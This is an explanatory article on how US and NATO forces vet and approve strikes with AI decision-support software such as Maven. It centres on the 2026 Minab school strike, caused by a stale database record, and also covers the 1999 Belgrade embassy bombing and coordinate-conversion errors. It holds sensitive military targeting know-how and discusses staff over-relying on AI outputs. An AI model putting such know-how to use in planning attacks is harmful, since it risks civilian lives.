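# Human authorisation of AI-assisted targeting and failures of the shared operating picture

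## How a strike is proposed, checked and approved

Targeting is the work of choosing what an armed force will attack, deciding how to attack it, and judging the result. Soldiers use the term "kill chain", or "strike chain", for the steps from finding a possible target to striking it. Authorisation comes late in the chain, when a person with the required authority decides that the force may strike a particular target. This person, the approver, seldom sees the evidence first-hand and relies on the analysts, imagery specialists, planners and lawyers who reviewed the target earlier. A growing share of the evidence passes through software that detects objects in images, merges reports, ranks possible targets or summarises documents.

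CNN's Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the United States has used AI more in its 2026 war with Iran than in any earlier conflict. On the first day of that war, American missiles hit a school in Minab, on a site that US records still listed as military, and members of Congress began to ask who or what had checked the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators at the end of April that "humans make decisions". Even if they do, a person acting in good faith and with full authority can rely on false information about a target, so it matters what each person in the chain can notice.

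### A fixed target

American doctrine calls targeting deliberate when staffs prepare the targets in advance, and dynamic when the targets appear or move during an operation. A student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officers, lists six phases of targeting: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, the mission, and an assessment afterwards. Most of the checking happens during target development, which may take place years before a strike.

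How binding a step is depends on where the rule comes from. The law of war binds everyone at all times. Instructions from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs bind the commands he addresses them to. Doctrine is a little less binding, because commanders follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances call for something else.

Suppose the target is a barracks. An intelligence analyst finds it in satellite images, or learns of it from intercepted messages or an informant, and opens a target record, which is a database entry with a reference number, coordinates, a description of the site and the reports that support the description. A fixed target cannot go forward without this record. The record may stay in the database after its justification no longer holds. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, Semafor, 2026) describes a list of targets that the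 United States has compiled over decades and that Central Command, its headquarters for the Middle East, maintains.

Someone then nominates the barracks for attack, and other analysts, some of them from agencies outside the command, vet the intelligence. They check whether the record's supporting reports bear out the site's stated identity, function and position. The rules are in the Target Development Standards, a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction with an enclosure on vetting, validation and the management of target lists. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, quotes its warning, printed in bold, that in extreme cases a lack of diligence at this stage can have "negative strategic repercussions". Vetters can catch a bad inference from the reports in the file, but it is much harder for them to notice a fact that never reached it.

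Validation is a separate required step, carried out by different people. Targeteers, the specialists who prepare targets, and military lawyers ask whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when, and against whom, a force may fire). They normally take the vetted identity as given, so if the record describes a barracks, the lawyer assesses an attack on a barracks.

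The staff must establish positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the object or person is a lawful military target. The Pentagon does not define "reasonable certainty" as a percentage. For a barracks, nearly all of that certainty comes from the record.

Staff must also compare the site with the no-strike list, a register of hospitals, schools, places of worship and other protected places that forces must not attack. A separate list covers lawful targets that carry restrictions, such as a power station that planners may disable but not destroy. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) revised their targeting doctrine, they added a discussion of how target lists and the no-strike list relate to each other. The check's weakness is that it finds only places already on the no-strike list, so a clinic's site passes the check if no analyst has entered it.

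Weapon specialists next choose a munition, and trained estimators work out what it would do to the surroundings. The two groups may repeat these steps, because a smaller bomb or a different fuze changes the estimate. In Van Hoofstat's (2017) slides on targeting, the circles around the aim point shrink from 500 metres at the first level of estimation to 20 metres at the fourth, and a fifth level estimates casualties. US policy requires such an estimate for a planned strike. It does not require a fuller review by civilian-harm specialists, who map the civilian surroundings and look for less dangerous ways to strike, although that review had become routine in recent years, according to unnamed officials in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. The estimate also depends on the record, because estimators do not normally count people inside a building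 as civilians if the record lists it as a barracks.

Then the barracks goes to the approver. Authorisation is always mandatory, and an operation's rules of engagement set the highest estimate of civilian deaths that a commander at each level may accept. The approver may see only a brief entry. One of Van Hoofstat's samples, for a headquarters in a Libyan scenario, lists a target number, a short description, the weapon (a Mk-82, a 500-pound bomb), the desired effect, and "HUMINT/SIGINT", meaning intelligence from human sources and intercepted signals. The casualty line reads "D:250, N:12", evidently the estimates for day and night, and the entry permits an attack only at night. A real target folder holds far more, and an approver can ask for it, but the entry itself gives a conclusion and the type of source, while the evidence is kept elsewhere.

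In Albergotti's account, human reviewers check the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike to confirm that they are legitimate. A computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images follows only if they notice an anomaly, and even then it is common practice, not a rule. Whether anyone can check the target at the moment of attack depends on the weapon. A pilot may see the building and can abort, but the crew that launches a cruise missile from hundreds of kilometres away works from coordinates.

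### A moving target

Suppose a drone crew spots a lorry that seems to be carrying a rocket launcher. The doctrinal sequence is find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The questions are the same as for the barracks, but a handful of people must answer them in minutes or hours. A sensor operator and a few analysts watch the video. The system keeps a track, its running record of the lorry's position, motion and identity. Staff in an operations centre check the no-strike list and estimate the harm to civilians around the lorry's current position, and must do both again if the lorry drives into a market. A lawyer advises the commander who holds the authority to engage. When troops are under fire, the rules of engagement may let a commander on the spot approve a strike with much less staff work, though the law of war still applies in full.

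There is almost no record of the lorry beyond what the crew and analysts have just written. Observers identify it by its appearance and its driver's behaviour, and they have to keep track of it. If it passes under a bridge and a similar lorry comes out, they must establish again that it is the same one. But they can look at the target one last time just before the strike, often through the same camera that found it.

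Staff have plenty of time to check a fixed target but may have old information, while for a moving target they have fresh information but little time. People can be misidentified even with fresh video. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification. That error led the Biden administration to build up the civilian-harm teams that the Los Angeles Times describes.

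NATO's cycle closely resembles the American one. The alliance's text is *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting (AJP-3.9)*, which the UK Ministry of Defence publishes as guidance for commanders and staffs. Its differences from US doctrine are mostly minor. The United States defines "target" more narrowly than NATO does, and reserves the right to follow its own doctrine in coalition operations. Allied operations also have a check that purely national ones lack. Each country can refuse a target that its own law or policy forbids, through an officer called the red card holder. The refusal keeps that country's forces out of the strike, but another ally may still carry it out.

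### Four kinds of error

Targeting errors come in many forms, but four kinds cover nearly all of the cases that matter here:

1. Wrong identity: the object is where the staff think it is, but it is not what they think it is and never was. A family car that analysts take for a bomber's car is an example.
2. Wrong place: the staff have identified a real military target, but the coordinates they send to the weapon belong to somewhere else. The gap between the stated and the true position is the target location error.
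3. Out of date: the information was correct when an analyst entered it, and the world has changed since. The barracks closed and a school moved in, or the lorry drove away.
4. Pictures that disagree between units: one headquarters has a vehicle on its display as friendly while another has it as unknown or hostile, or one unit has corrected a target's position and the correction never reached the unit that fires.

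These kinds of error can overlap. When a barracks has closed but is still recorded as a barracks, the record is out of date and the staff are also wrong about what the building is. We treat "out of date" as a separate kind because it needs a different remedy. Rereading the original evidence more carefully may expose a wrong identity, but it will only confirm an out-of-date record, because the evidence was sound at the time. Exposing an out-of-date record takes a new observation. If the location is wrong, someone needs to measure it again or compare the coordinates with an image of the intended building. A disagreement between units is found only when someone compares their two pictures. A legal review of the file won't reveal any of these errors unless the file already contains a clue.

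### Where software enters

Software is used at several points in the chain. Automated target recognition (ATR) software detects and classifies objects in sensor data. Data fusion combines reports from several sensors or agencies, so that a radar return and a drone image of the same vehicle appear as one item on a display. Ranking software orders possible targets by priority or matches them with weapons. Language models summarise documents and draft text. Software that does any of this but leaves the choice to people is called a decision-support system.

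Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official who helped write its AI policy, told ABC News that a 2019 model could report that an image contained twenty people (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). He said a current system can add that none of them was there the day before and that they are standing beside a particular kind of vehicle, and can recommend which aircraft or artillery should strike. "It can almost write the first draft of the intelligence report", he said. This changes the reviewer's task, because a drafted report already contains some interpretation and can't be verified simply by checking a count of people against the photograph.

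The main American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme, whose founding director was the retired general Jack Shanahan. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the deputy defense secretary made Maven a program of record in March 2026.

Officials have described Maven publicly in general terms. In a video Palantir posted in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed how the software identifies potential targets and moves them into a "workflow" for military leaders. He said staff had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Michael Kurilla, the retired general who led Central Command until 2025, said the system he built there could handle over a thousand moving or newly found targets every 24 hours. Lyngaas describes that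 system as an AI-supported kill chain. Neither man gave an error rate in the remarks Lyngaas reports. Palantir's spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".

More detail comes from press reports, much of it from anonymous sources. According to the Los Angeles Times, Maven draws on more than 150 data inputs and sits between the first intelligence and the later stages of review. People involved in the Pentagon's inquiry into the Minab strike told the paper that, before the attack on Iran, much of the work of preparing target lists took several minutes, when it used to take staff hours. They also said that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale information, though it was not clear why they expected this. Their account suggests that some people in the chain believed Maven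 performed a check that the vendor says it never undertook to provide.

Reports differ on what language models do in targeting. Albergotti writes that Anthropic's model Claude scans and summarises documents for Maven, while Maven itself can suggest targets and help to rank ways of attacking them. Albergotti also writes that the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets rather than fixed ones it already knows. Lyngaas's sources go further, saying that tools like Claude sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders. The two accounts may be closer in practice than they look, because a summary that opens with a particular site draws a planner's attention to it, whatever the designers intended. The model in use may also have changed, since the Pentagon has broken with Anthropic and, as Lee reports, signed agreements with seven other companies in the spring of 2026.

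Sources also differ on Maven's scope. CSIS analysts say its makers built it to provide a common intelligence picture, and that it does not plan missions or keep aircraft out of each other's way, as a full operating picture would. The Los Angeles Times describes its uses as ranging from targeting to command and control. Maven's role has been growing, so both descriptions may be accurate for different times or users.

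Shanahan told Albergotti there is a risk of "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs and short-circuiting critical human review". The risk comes from what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it.

### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that they are attacking military objectives and not civilians, civilian objects or places under special protection. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations.

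The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so Article 57 does not bind it as a treaty, though the American position is close in substance. The July 2023 revision of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual instructs commanders to presume that a person or object is protected unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective. It also calls for feasible precautions and explains "feasible" in much the same words as Britain does. American lawyers do dispute where particular duties come from. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), the United States objected to a paragraph that tied the duty to minimise civilian harm to the principle of distinction, which separates military objectives from civilians. It traces that duty instead to proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain.

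The duty requires effort but not a correct result. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that an investigator would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and, by extension, on any AI system behind it. A commander who approves a strike on a school after a diligent search may have broken no rule, but skipping an easy check may break one even if the target turns out to be military. United Nations investigators have applied this test to Minab and concluded that the United States failed it. The Pentagon declined to comment on the finding.

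Software complicates the question of which checks are "feasible". Commanders who must approve hundreds of targets a day can say that a long manual check of each was impracticable. But that is harder to argue if a program can compare this year's satellite image with an old one in minutes. Lyngaas notes that no explicit legal limit has emerged on where in the chain a force may use AI. The law makes the commander responsible and leaves the choice of tools open.

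### Directive 3000.09

The American rule that officials cite most often on human control is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate". According to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article on the law and security website Just Security, this is deliberate. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the right level changes with the environment in which the weapon operates.

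The requirement concerns design, training and the way a force uses a weapon, and does not oblige a person to approve each shot. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and the Pentagon permits such weapons. Outside a few mostly defensive uses, three senior officials must approve them before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, discussing the directive's earlier version, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in Pentagon policy, and the drafters did not add it in 2023. A Pentagon official nevertheless told Lyngaas that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", a claim the text does not support.

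The directive may not apply to Maven. It excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and software that proposes a target to a planner is, on the ordinary reading, not a weapon. CSIS's analysts complain that people still picture a drone or a missile when they read the directive, while the software that selects targets is not covered. Just Security's article is more cautious and finds it unclear where AI that proposes courses of action would fall.

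Maven could, however, arguably fall under the directive, whose definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes cueing potential targets to operators and prioritising selected ones. The Pentagon's own dictionary also defines a weapon system as including equipment related to the weapon. Even then, Maven would need no senior review, because purely semi-autonomous systems are exempt. But its developers would have to use data sources that relevant personnel can audit, test it realistically, and watch for changes in the operating environment that call for new tests. For a system that depends on old records, those duties might matter more than senior review.

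Even then, the directive would fit the problem only loosely. It mainly addresses "unintended engagements", chiefly the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. If an error in the record leads a commander to believe that a building is a barracks and approve an attack on it, and the missile hits that building, the weapon has done what its operators intended.

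US, British and NATO policies on AI apply to targeting software, but their wording on human judgement and oversight does not specify what a reviewer should check. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in all its uses of AI. According to a comparison in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles pair judgement and care with clear human responsibility.

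The directive's standing became uncertain in 2026. In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a January Pentagon memo had "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgment. Lyngaas found in May that the 2023 directive was still in effect, and the Pentagon was still invoking it, so the memo does not seem to have repealed it. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September. As of October, the 2023 text was still the latest public version, though the Pentagon may have issued an update without releasing it. NSPM-11 also calls for a separate policy on AI in national security systems generally, which might suit software like Maven better. A Senate committee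 has approved its own provisions on human judgment, which Liang describes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

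## Out-of-date target records and the Minab school strike

American analysts reviewed the building in Minab several times in the years before the strike, and each time they left its description in the targeting database unchanged. Even when no one is careless, a target record can pass repeated reviews as the site's use changes, because of how analysts make records and what later reviewers compare them with.

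### How a record outlives its evidence

An analyst's record of a site can contain little information. According to ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, an entry in the main American database might contain a satellite photo with an Excel spreadsheet. Planners still copy the entry into a list of possible targets, and later planners start from that list rather than from scratch.

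A reviewer who compares a new image with the old one may see that the building has changed. Rereading the entry alongside the reports on file only tests the first analyst's reasoning, and if that reasoning was sound, the entry will pass every time. Suppose an analyst correctly labels a building as a barracks in 2012, the soldiers leave in 2015, and colleagues reread the file in 2018, 2021 and 2024. They have then approved the label three times on the basis of one observation. A planner who sees that the site passed its review in 2024 will probably assume the information is recent, though nobody has looked at the building for twelve years.

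Keeping a label also takes less work than changing it. A reviewer who agrees with the entry can move on, but one who disagrees needs evidence, the consent of whoever maintains the record, and someone to enter the correction, which may then reach only one copy of the record. These obstacles are small, but they all make the old description more likely to stay, especially when a reviewer has several hundred entries to clear.

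How many records go wrong in this way depends on how fast sites change and how long ago someone last looked. The following example is illustrative, and its rates are assumptions, not measurements. If 1% of sites change use each year, a site has a 99% chance of keeping its use through any one year, and a 0.99^7 chance, or 93.2%, of keeping it through seven. The other 6.8% of records are wrong, or about 68 in every 1,000. In general, the wrong share after n years is 1 − (1 − r)^n, where r is the yearly rate of change. For 1,000 records, all of the same age, the formula gives these numbers of wrong ones:

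| Years since anyone observed the site | If 0.5% change each year | If 1% change each year | If 3% change each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| 7 | 34 | 68 | 192 |
| 10 | 49 | 96 | 263 |
| 20 | 95 | 182 | 456 |

Rereading a file without new images does not reset the number of years over which it may have gone out of date. If reviewers had reread all 1,000 records last year without new images, a planner who trusted the review dates would expect about 10 errors at the 1% rate, but there would be 68.

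The table includes every change of use, but many changes make no legal difference. A barracks that becomes an ammunition depot, for example, is still a lawful target. If one changed site in ten became a school, a clinic or housing, about seven of the 68 wrong records would be for places that nobody may attack. The rate of change would also vary between sites, since a base on the edge of a growing town is likely to change faster than a missile silo. The figures can't be applied directly to an opening-day target list, because planners do not choose those targets at random and may examine them more carefully than others.

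### MIDB and its unfinished replacement

In the United States, many of these records are in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, is responsible for it. Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late* (2024) describes MIDB as the Pentagon's main repository for "foundational military intelligence", the standing information on other countries' armed forces and infrastructure. The database dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual input, according to *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), by Bloomberg reporters in the Los Angeles Times.

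Those reporters also read a non-public April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine. Under that revision, MIDB is still the authoritative repository and serves as the national database for all target lists and no-strike lists. Checking a proposed target against the no-strike list is therefore less independent than it appears, because both come from the same database. The omission that leaves a school labelled as military also keeps it off the no-strike list.

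The Pentagon has long known about the database's problems. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found in *Defense Intelligence* (2020) that the database could not meet current needs. DIA had begun work in 2018 on a successor, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which is meant to take in far more data and automate much of the handling. Its completion date has kept moving. In November 2023 DIA's director, Scott Berrier, expected full operation in 2025, according to ClearanceJobs. By October 2024 the agency had postponed it to 2026. Katherine Bukolt, who managed the programme, later gave early 2026 as the target, after which DIA would retire MIDB, according to Defense Daily's *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*. In June 2026 both systems were in use, and the full move to MARS was years behind schedule.

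Part of the difficulty is technical. OODA Loop, a technology and security site, says that hundreds of other applications, some of them old, depend on MIDB's data, and that engineers must test every link before they can switch over. GAO noted that MARS has to absorb signals, text and imagery, and that no single data model can hold all three. GAO's only recommendation was that DIA better plan how to consult the system's users. DIA issued such a plan in June 2021, but it did not prevent the later delays.

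Even a finished MARS might not have corrected a particular school's record, because someone's observation still has to reach the database. People familiar with the systems told Bloomberg that at least two of those in which analysts comment on images have historically not been connected to the authoritative database. An analyst can therefore notice a change and record it in what looks like the proper place without updating the target record. The April doctrine acknowledges the wider problem, stating that targeting happens in many places at once, "yet no single interoperable solution has emerged".

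Staff have sometimes updated old records by hand. In the mid-2010s, some American data on Syria, which had been a low priority, turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it. From 2017, as relations with North Korea worsened, the agencies did the same for several thousand targets there, using new satellite images and other fresh intelligence. Updating the critical information took more than a year. A command that learns how old its records are only after it is ordered to attack can't do this. It may also lack the people. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, called targeting a moribund career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and said that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

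### How the Minab site came to be struck

The US government has said little officially about the Minab strike. The Pentagon says it is investigating, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has told Congress he is committed to transparency. Everything known about what happened inside the command comes from officials who spoke anonymously, most of them to Bloomberg. The history of the site is better established, because anyone can buy the satellite images.

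Those images show a school gradually separating from a base. The building once stood inside a compound used by the naval arm of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty International's analysis, which Military Times cites, found that a dividing wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The Los Angeles Times dates the completion of the walls and separate entrances to about 2017, which fits Amnesty's dates if builders finished the entrances after the wall. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch, rows for assembly and play markings. The base was still less than 100 yards away. Reuters found that the school had its own website, was active on social media and appeared in Iranian business listings, which supports the inference from the images that the building was a school.

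According to unnamed people familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry, an analyst examining possible future targets in Iran noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a note about them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database, and the note never reached commanders. The New York Times had earlier reported a slightly different version, in which an analyst noticed that the building looked like a school and told one other person. The two accounts could describe the same event. In both, an analyst had the right information almost seven years before the strike. The later reviews of the building, also known only from unnamed sources, did not lead anyone to update the database.

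The New York Times also reported that targeting officials were using imagery that nobody had updated in seven years. Taken literally, that means the images dated from about 2019, after the walls were completed and after the 2018 image with the painted playground. If so, the age of the images can't be the whole explanation, because the change was already visible. The military label would have been older than the images, and people who looked at them would have interpreted them based on the label. However, "seven years" may be approximate, and the military's images may have been less clear than the commercial ones. The unpublished report could presumably settle this.

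In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that the order shortened the time for finalising targets. The Guard's navy was high on the list because it can disrupt shipping in the Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz. Planners entered the Minab site into Maven with other possible targets, still under its old classification, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. The officials' account, as reported, does not make clear whether the software or a planner recommended it. Military Times cites a separate CNN report, based on sources briefed on preliminary findings, that Central Command created the coordinates using outdated DIA intelligence.

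Two reviews might still have stopped the strike. One is target vetting, an optional process under doctrine that the commander can start once the target list exists. Vetters look at new imagery and at any disagreement about what a site is, so a proper search might have found the analyst's remark. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping vetting for the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Central Command did vet targets before the war, but according to The Decoder's summary of the report, nobody has established whether it started this process.

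The other is the customary review by civilian-harm specialists, none of whom looked at the Minab site, according to the officials. Hegseth had cut several civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people in all, and Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten to one. Military Times, citing Politico, dates the cuts to February, the month of the strike. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to keep the group out of planning and operations. More staff would not have changed that decision. It is uncertain whether a review would have identified the school. Specialists who map the civilian surroundings of a target have a reason to look at ordinary maps and local websites, where the school was easy to find. But even the old team of ten would have had to review about 100 targets each to cover everything American forces hit on the first day.

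On 28 February two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the two-storey school and its grounds. The officials said some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. According to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026), Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible. The government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump said in June that it might never be possible to determine fault, and that he did not think the United States was to blame.

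Counts of the dead range from more than 150 to nearly 200. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, gives at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12. Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026), published in The Intercept on 11 March, gives at least 175, and the Associated Press article *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) gives more than 165. Bloomberg's June article estimated nearly 200 dead, including 120 children, while its September article gave more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iran's Press TV reported 168 dead, of whom 123 were children aged 7 to 12, and the Russian state outlet Sputnik repeated those figures in November. The two Bloomberg articles and Press TV give similar figures for the number of children.

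### The dispute over cause

On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and if so whether a human had verified it. Within a week Albergotti reported that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed humans. They said officials had failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite images, and analysts had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti thought AI would be unlikely to make this error, since a program could have examined more images and an internet search could have found the school.

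The June reporting supports part of this. A human did fail to get a correction into a human-maintained database. But at least one analyst had recognised the changes, so they were not too subtle to see, and the failure lay in passing the observation on. The claim about AI is weaker. Software that compares new images with old ones might well have caught the error, but only if someone had supplied the new images and asked for the comparison. A program given only the old record would have been no better placed than a person to detect the error, and Albergotti himself writes that human reviewers with outdated information had little reason to suspect anything.

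About six months later, officials directly involved in the inquiry described to Bloomberg an accumulation of smaller errors, including some that involved AI. They thought some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven. The Bloomberg sources were closer to the evidence than Albergotti's, who spoke before investigators submitted their findings. But they are also officials of the institution under investigation, and readers can't tell how many there were or what each saw.

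Palantir responded that there is no evidence its software was at fault, and it disclaims responsibility for the underlying data. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but added that staff often understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. The company's disclaimer concerns contractual obligations and does not address what Maven's display showed about the age of a record. That information would help to judge whether staff had any reason to expect a warning about old intelligence. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the matter.

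*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that officials told CNN senior commanders had ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on possible targets in Iran for the sake of "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike. This is consistent with Bloomberg's report that the analyst's remark never reached commanders if the warnings concerned the age of the records in general and did not mention the school. Commanders who received them would then have known that some records were probably wrong, but not that the school's was. If CNN's sources are right, it is harder to attribute the strike to bad luck with a database. Shanahan similarly told Bloomberg that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

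These explanations are largely compatible because they mostly concern different moments. The record was wrong years before anyone loaded it into Maven, and planners using the same file without Maven could have proposed the same target. A correct record would have taken the building off the list whatever software the staff used, so Albergotti's sources better explain where the error came from. Over-reliance on Maven, haste and the missing civilian-harm review help to explain why nobody caught it. It is still unclear how much Maven contributed, because the officials did not say whether the hours it saved in preparing target lists had previously been spent examining new images or only moving data between systems.

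### The UN finding and the unpublished report

In September 2026 the UN's independent fact-finding mission on Iran reported to the Human Rights Council that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to the Hindustan Times. The report covers the Minab strike and another on the same day in Lamerd, which scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and a residential area and killed 22 people. The mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school in Minab was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

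The report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than the proof a criminal court would need. The mission's reasoning rests on the duty to check, not on anyone having known that the building was a school. The public evidence on that duty is strong, because a recent image or a web search would have raised a doubt. It is harder to judge from outside how far beyond negligence the failure went. On that question, an ignored warning would be much more serious than a lost remark, so CNN's claim matters legally too.

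The Pentagon's own inquiry began in March, led by an Air Force general whom Cooper appointed from outside Central Command. The findings reached the command in April and stayed there for further review. Meanwhile, the Pentagon put off the third stage of battle damage assessment, which normally follows a notable strike. Staff carried out the first two stages, which establish basic facts such as whether the weapon hit the intended target, within a week. In the third, analysts, usually from DIA, examine all the available intelligence. Nobody had ordered it as of early July, according to CNN's sources, one of whom said it could not run at the same time as the independent inquiry. Another official complained that Central Command had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews, although commanders still launching strikes on Iran could have used it. Those commanders may have kept working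 from records with the same weaknesses.

Congress has tried several times to get the report released. In June senators moved to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted it, and in July a group led by Kirsten Gillibrand demanded the findings within a week. In mid-October the report was still unpublished. Hegseth's advisers had told some Pentagon personnel that they planned to hold it until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, though nobody had made a final decision on timing. The House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of its completion. That leaves the Pentagon some control over the deadline, because it still describes the investigation as ongoing, although officials told Bloomberg that the report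 had been all but complete for months. The Senate's draft also includes a provision to compel release.

On 22 November, after the elections, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian digest that draws on The Atlantic, still listed the cause of the strike among the things the Pentagon had not explained. The same day, Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) relayed a Press TV report that Iran had begun legal proceedings over the strike in the United States and four European countries.

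### Belgrade, 1999

The US government has fully explained an earlier American error of this type. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had nominated the target, believing it was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav agency that dealt in arms. In July George Tenet, the CIA's director, told the House intelligence committee that the method used to locate the building was faulty, that the databases could not reveal the fault, and that the review process detected neither problem.

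The CIA had the directorate's correct street address but no map that showed the building. An intelligence officer therefore estimated its position by comparing the address with the known positions of numbered buildings on other streets. Soldiers learn techniques like this to find a rough location on the ground, but Tenet called it totally inappropriate for precision targeting, since it assumes that house numbers run evenly from one street to the next. The officer's estimate fell on the embassy, about 300 metres from the real headquarters.

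A database check should then have revealed the embassy, because an embassy belongs on any no-strike list. But China had moved its embassy in 1996, and the American databases still had it at its old address across the river. Satellite images showed an office building of about the right kind, and Tenet said that it had no flag or other marking that would have identified it as an embassy from above. Thomas Pickering, the American diplomat who explained the bombing to the Chinese government in June 1999, said that US officials had visited the new embassy several times, but nobody had entered its location in the targeting databases. He described the review in the European theatre as circular, because reviewers checked the target's coordinates against information that had come from the original mistake.

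Someone had doubts in this case too. Tenet told the committee that an intelligence officer suspected the building was not the directorate's headquarters and telephoned colleagues about it. He did not suspect that it was an embassy, and his doubts did not stop the attack.

The Minab record was once correct but became wrong as the site changed. In Belgrade, the coordinates had never been the directorate's, and the out-of-date entry was the embassy's, in the database that should have protected it. A recent satellite image might have saved the school, because its playground was visible from space, but it would have done little for the embassy, where the reviewers needed to ask somebody who had been there.

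## How coordinates are passed on and corrupted

In Belgrade, an officer worked out the wrong coordinates. Correct coordinates can also become wrong on the way to the weapon, because people and machines copy, convert and shorten them several times, and each recipient has to understand what they refer to.

Suppose a soldier wants an aircraft to bomb a house he can see. He measures the distance and direction to the house with a laser rangefinder and a compass, and a handheld device combines these with his own position, found by satellite, to calculate the house's coordinates. He reads them over the radio to a headquarters, where staff write them down, check them and pass them to an aircrew. A crew member types them into the aircraft's computer, which loads them into the bomb. By then the coordinates have been passed on four times. Coordinates for a fixed target come from a map or a satellite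 image and are stored in a database, but people still copy and convert them.

### What can change on the way

Navigators write the same latitude in several formats. For example, 34° 15' 50" (degrees, minutes and seconds) equals 34° 15.833' (decimal minutes) and 34.2639° (decimal degrees). If a soldier reads out "34, 15, 50" and the listener types it into a field for decimal minutes, it becomes 34° 15.50', which is a third of a minute too far south. A minute of latitude is about one nautical mile, which the navigation text *Navigational Errors* gives as exactly 1,852 metres, so the point moves about 617 metres.

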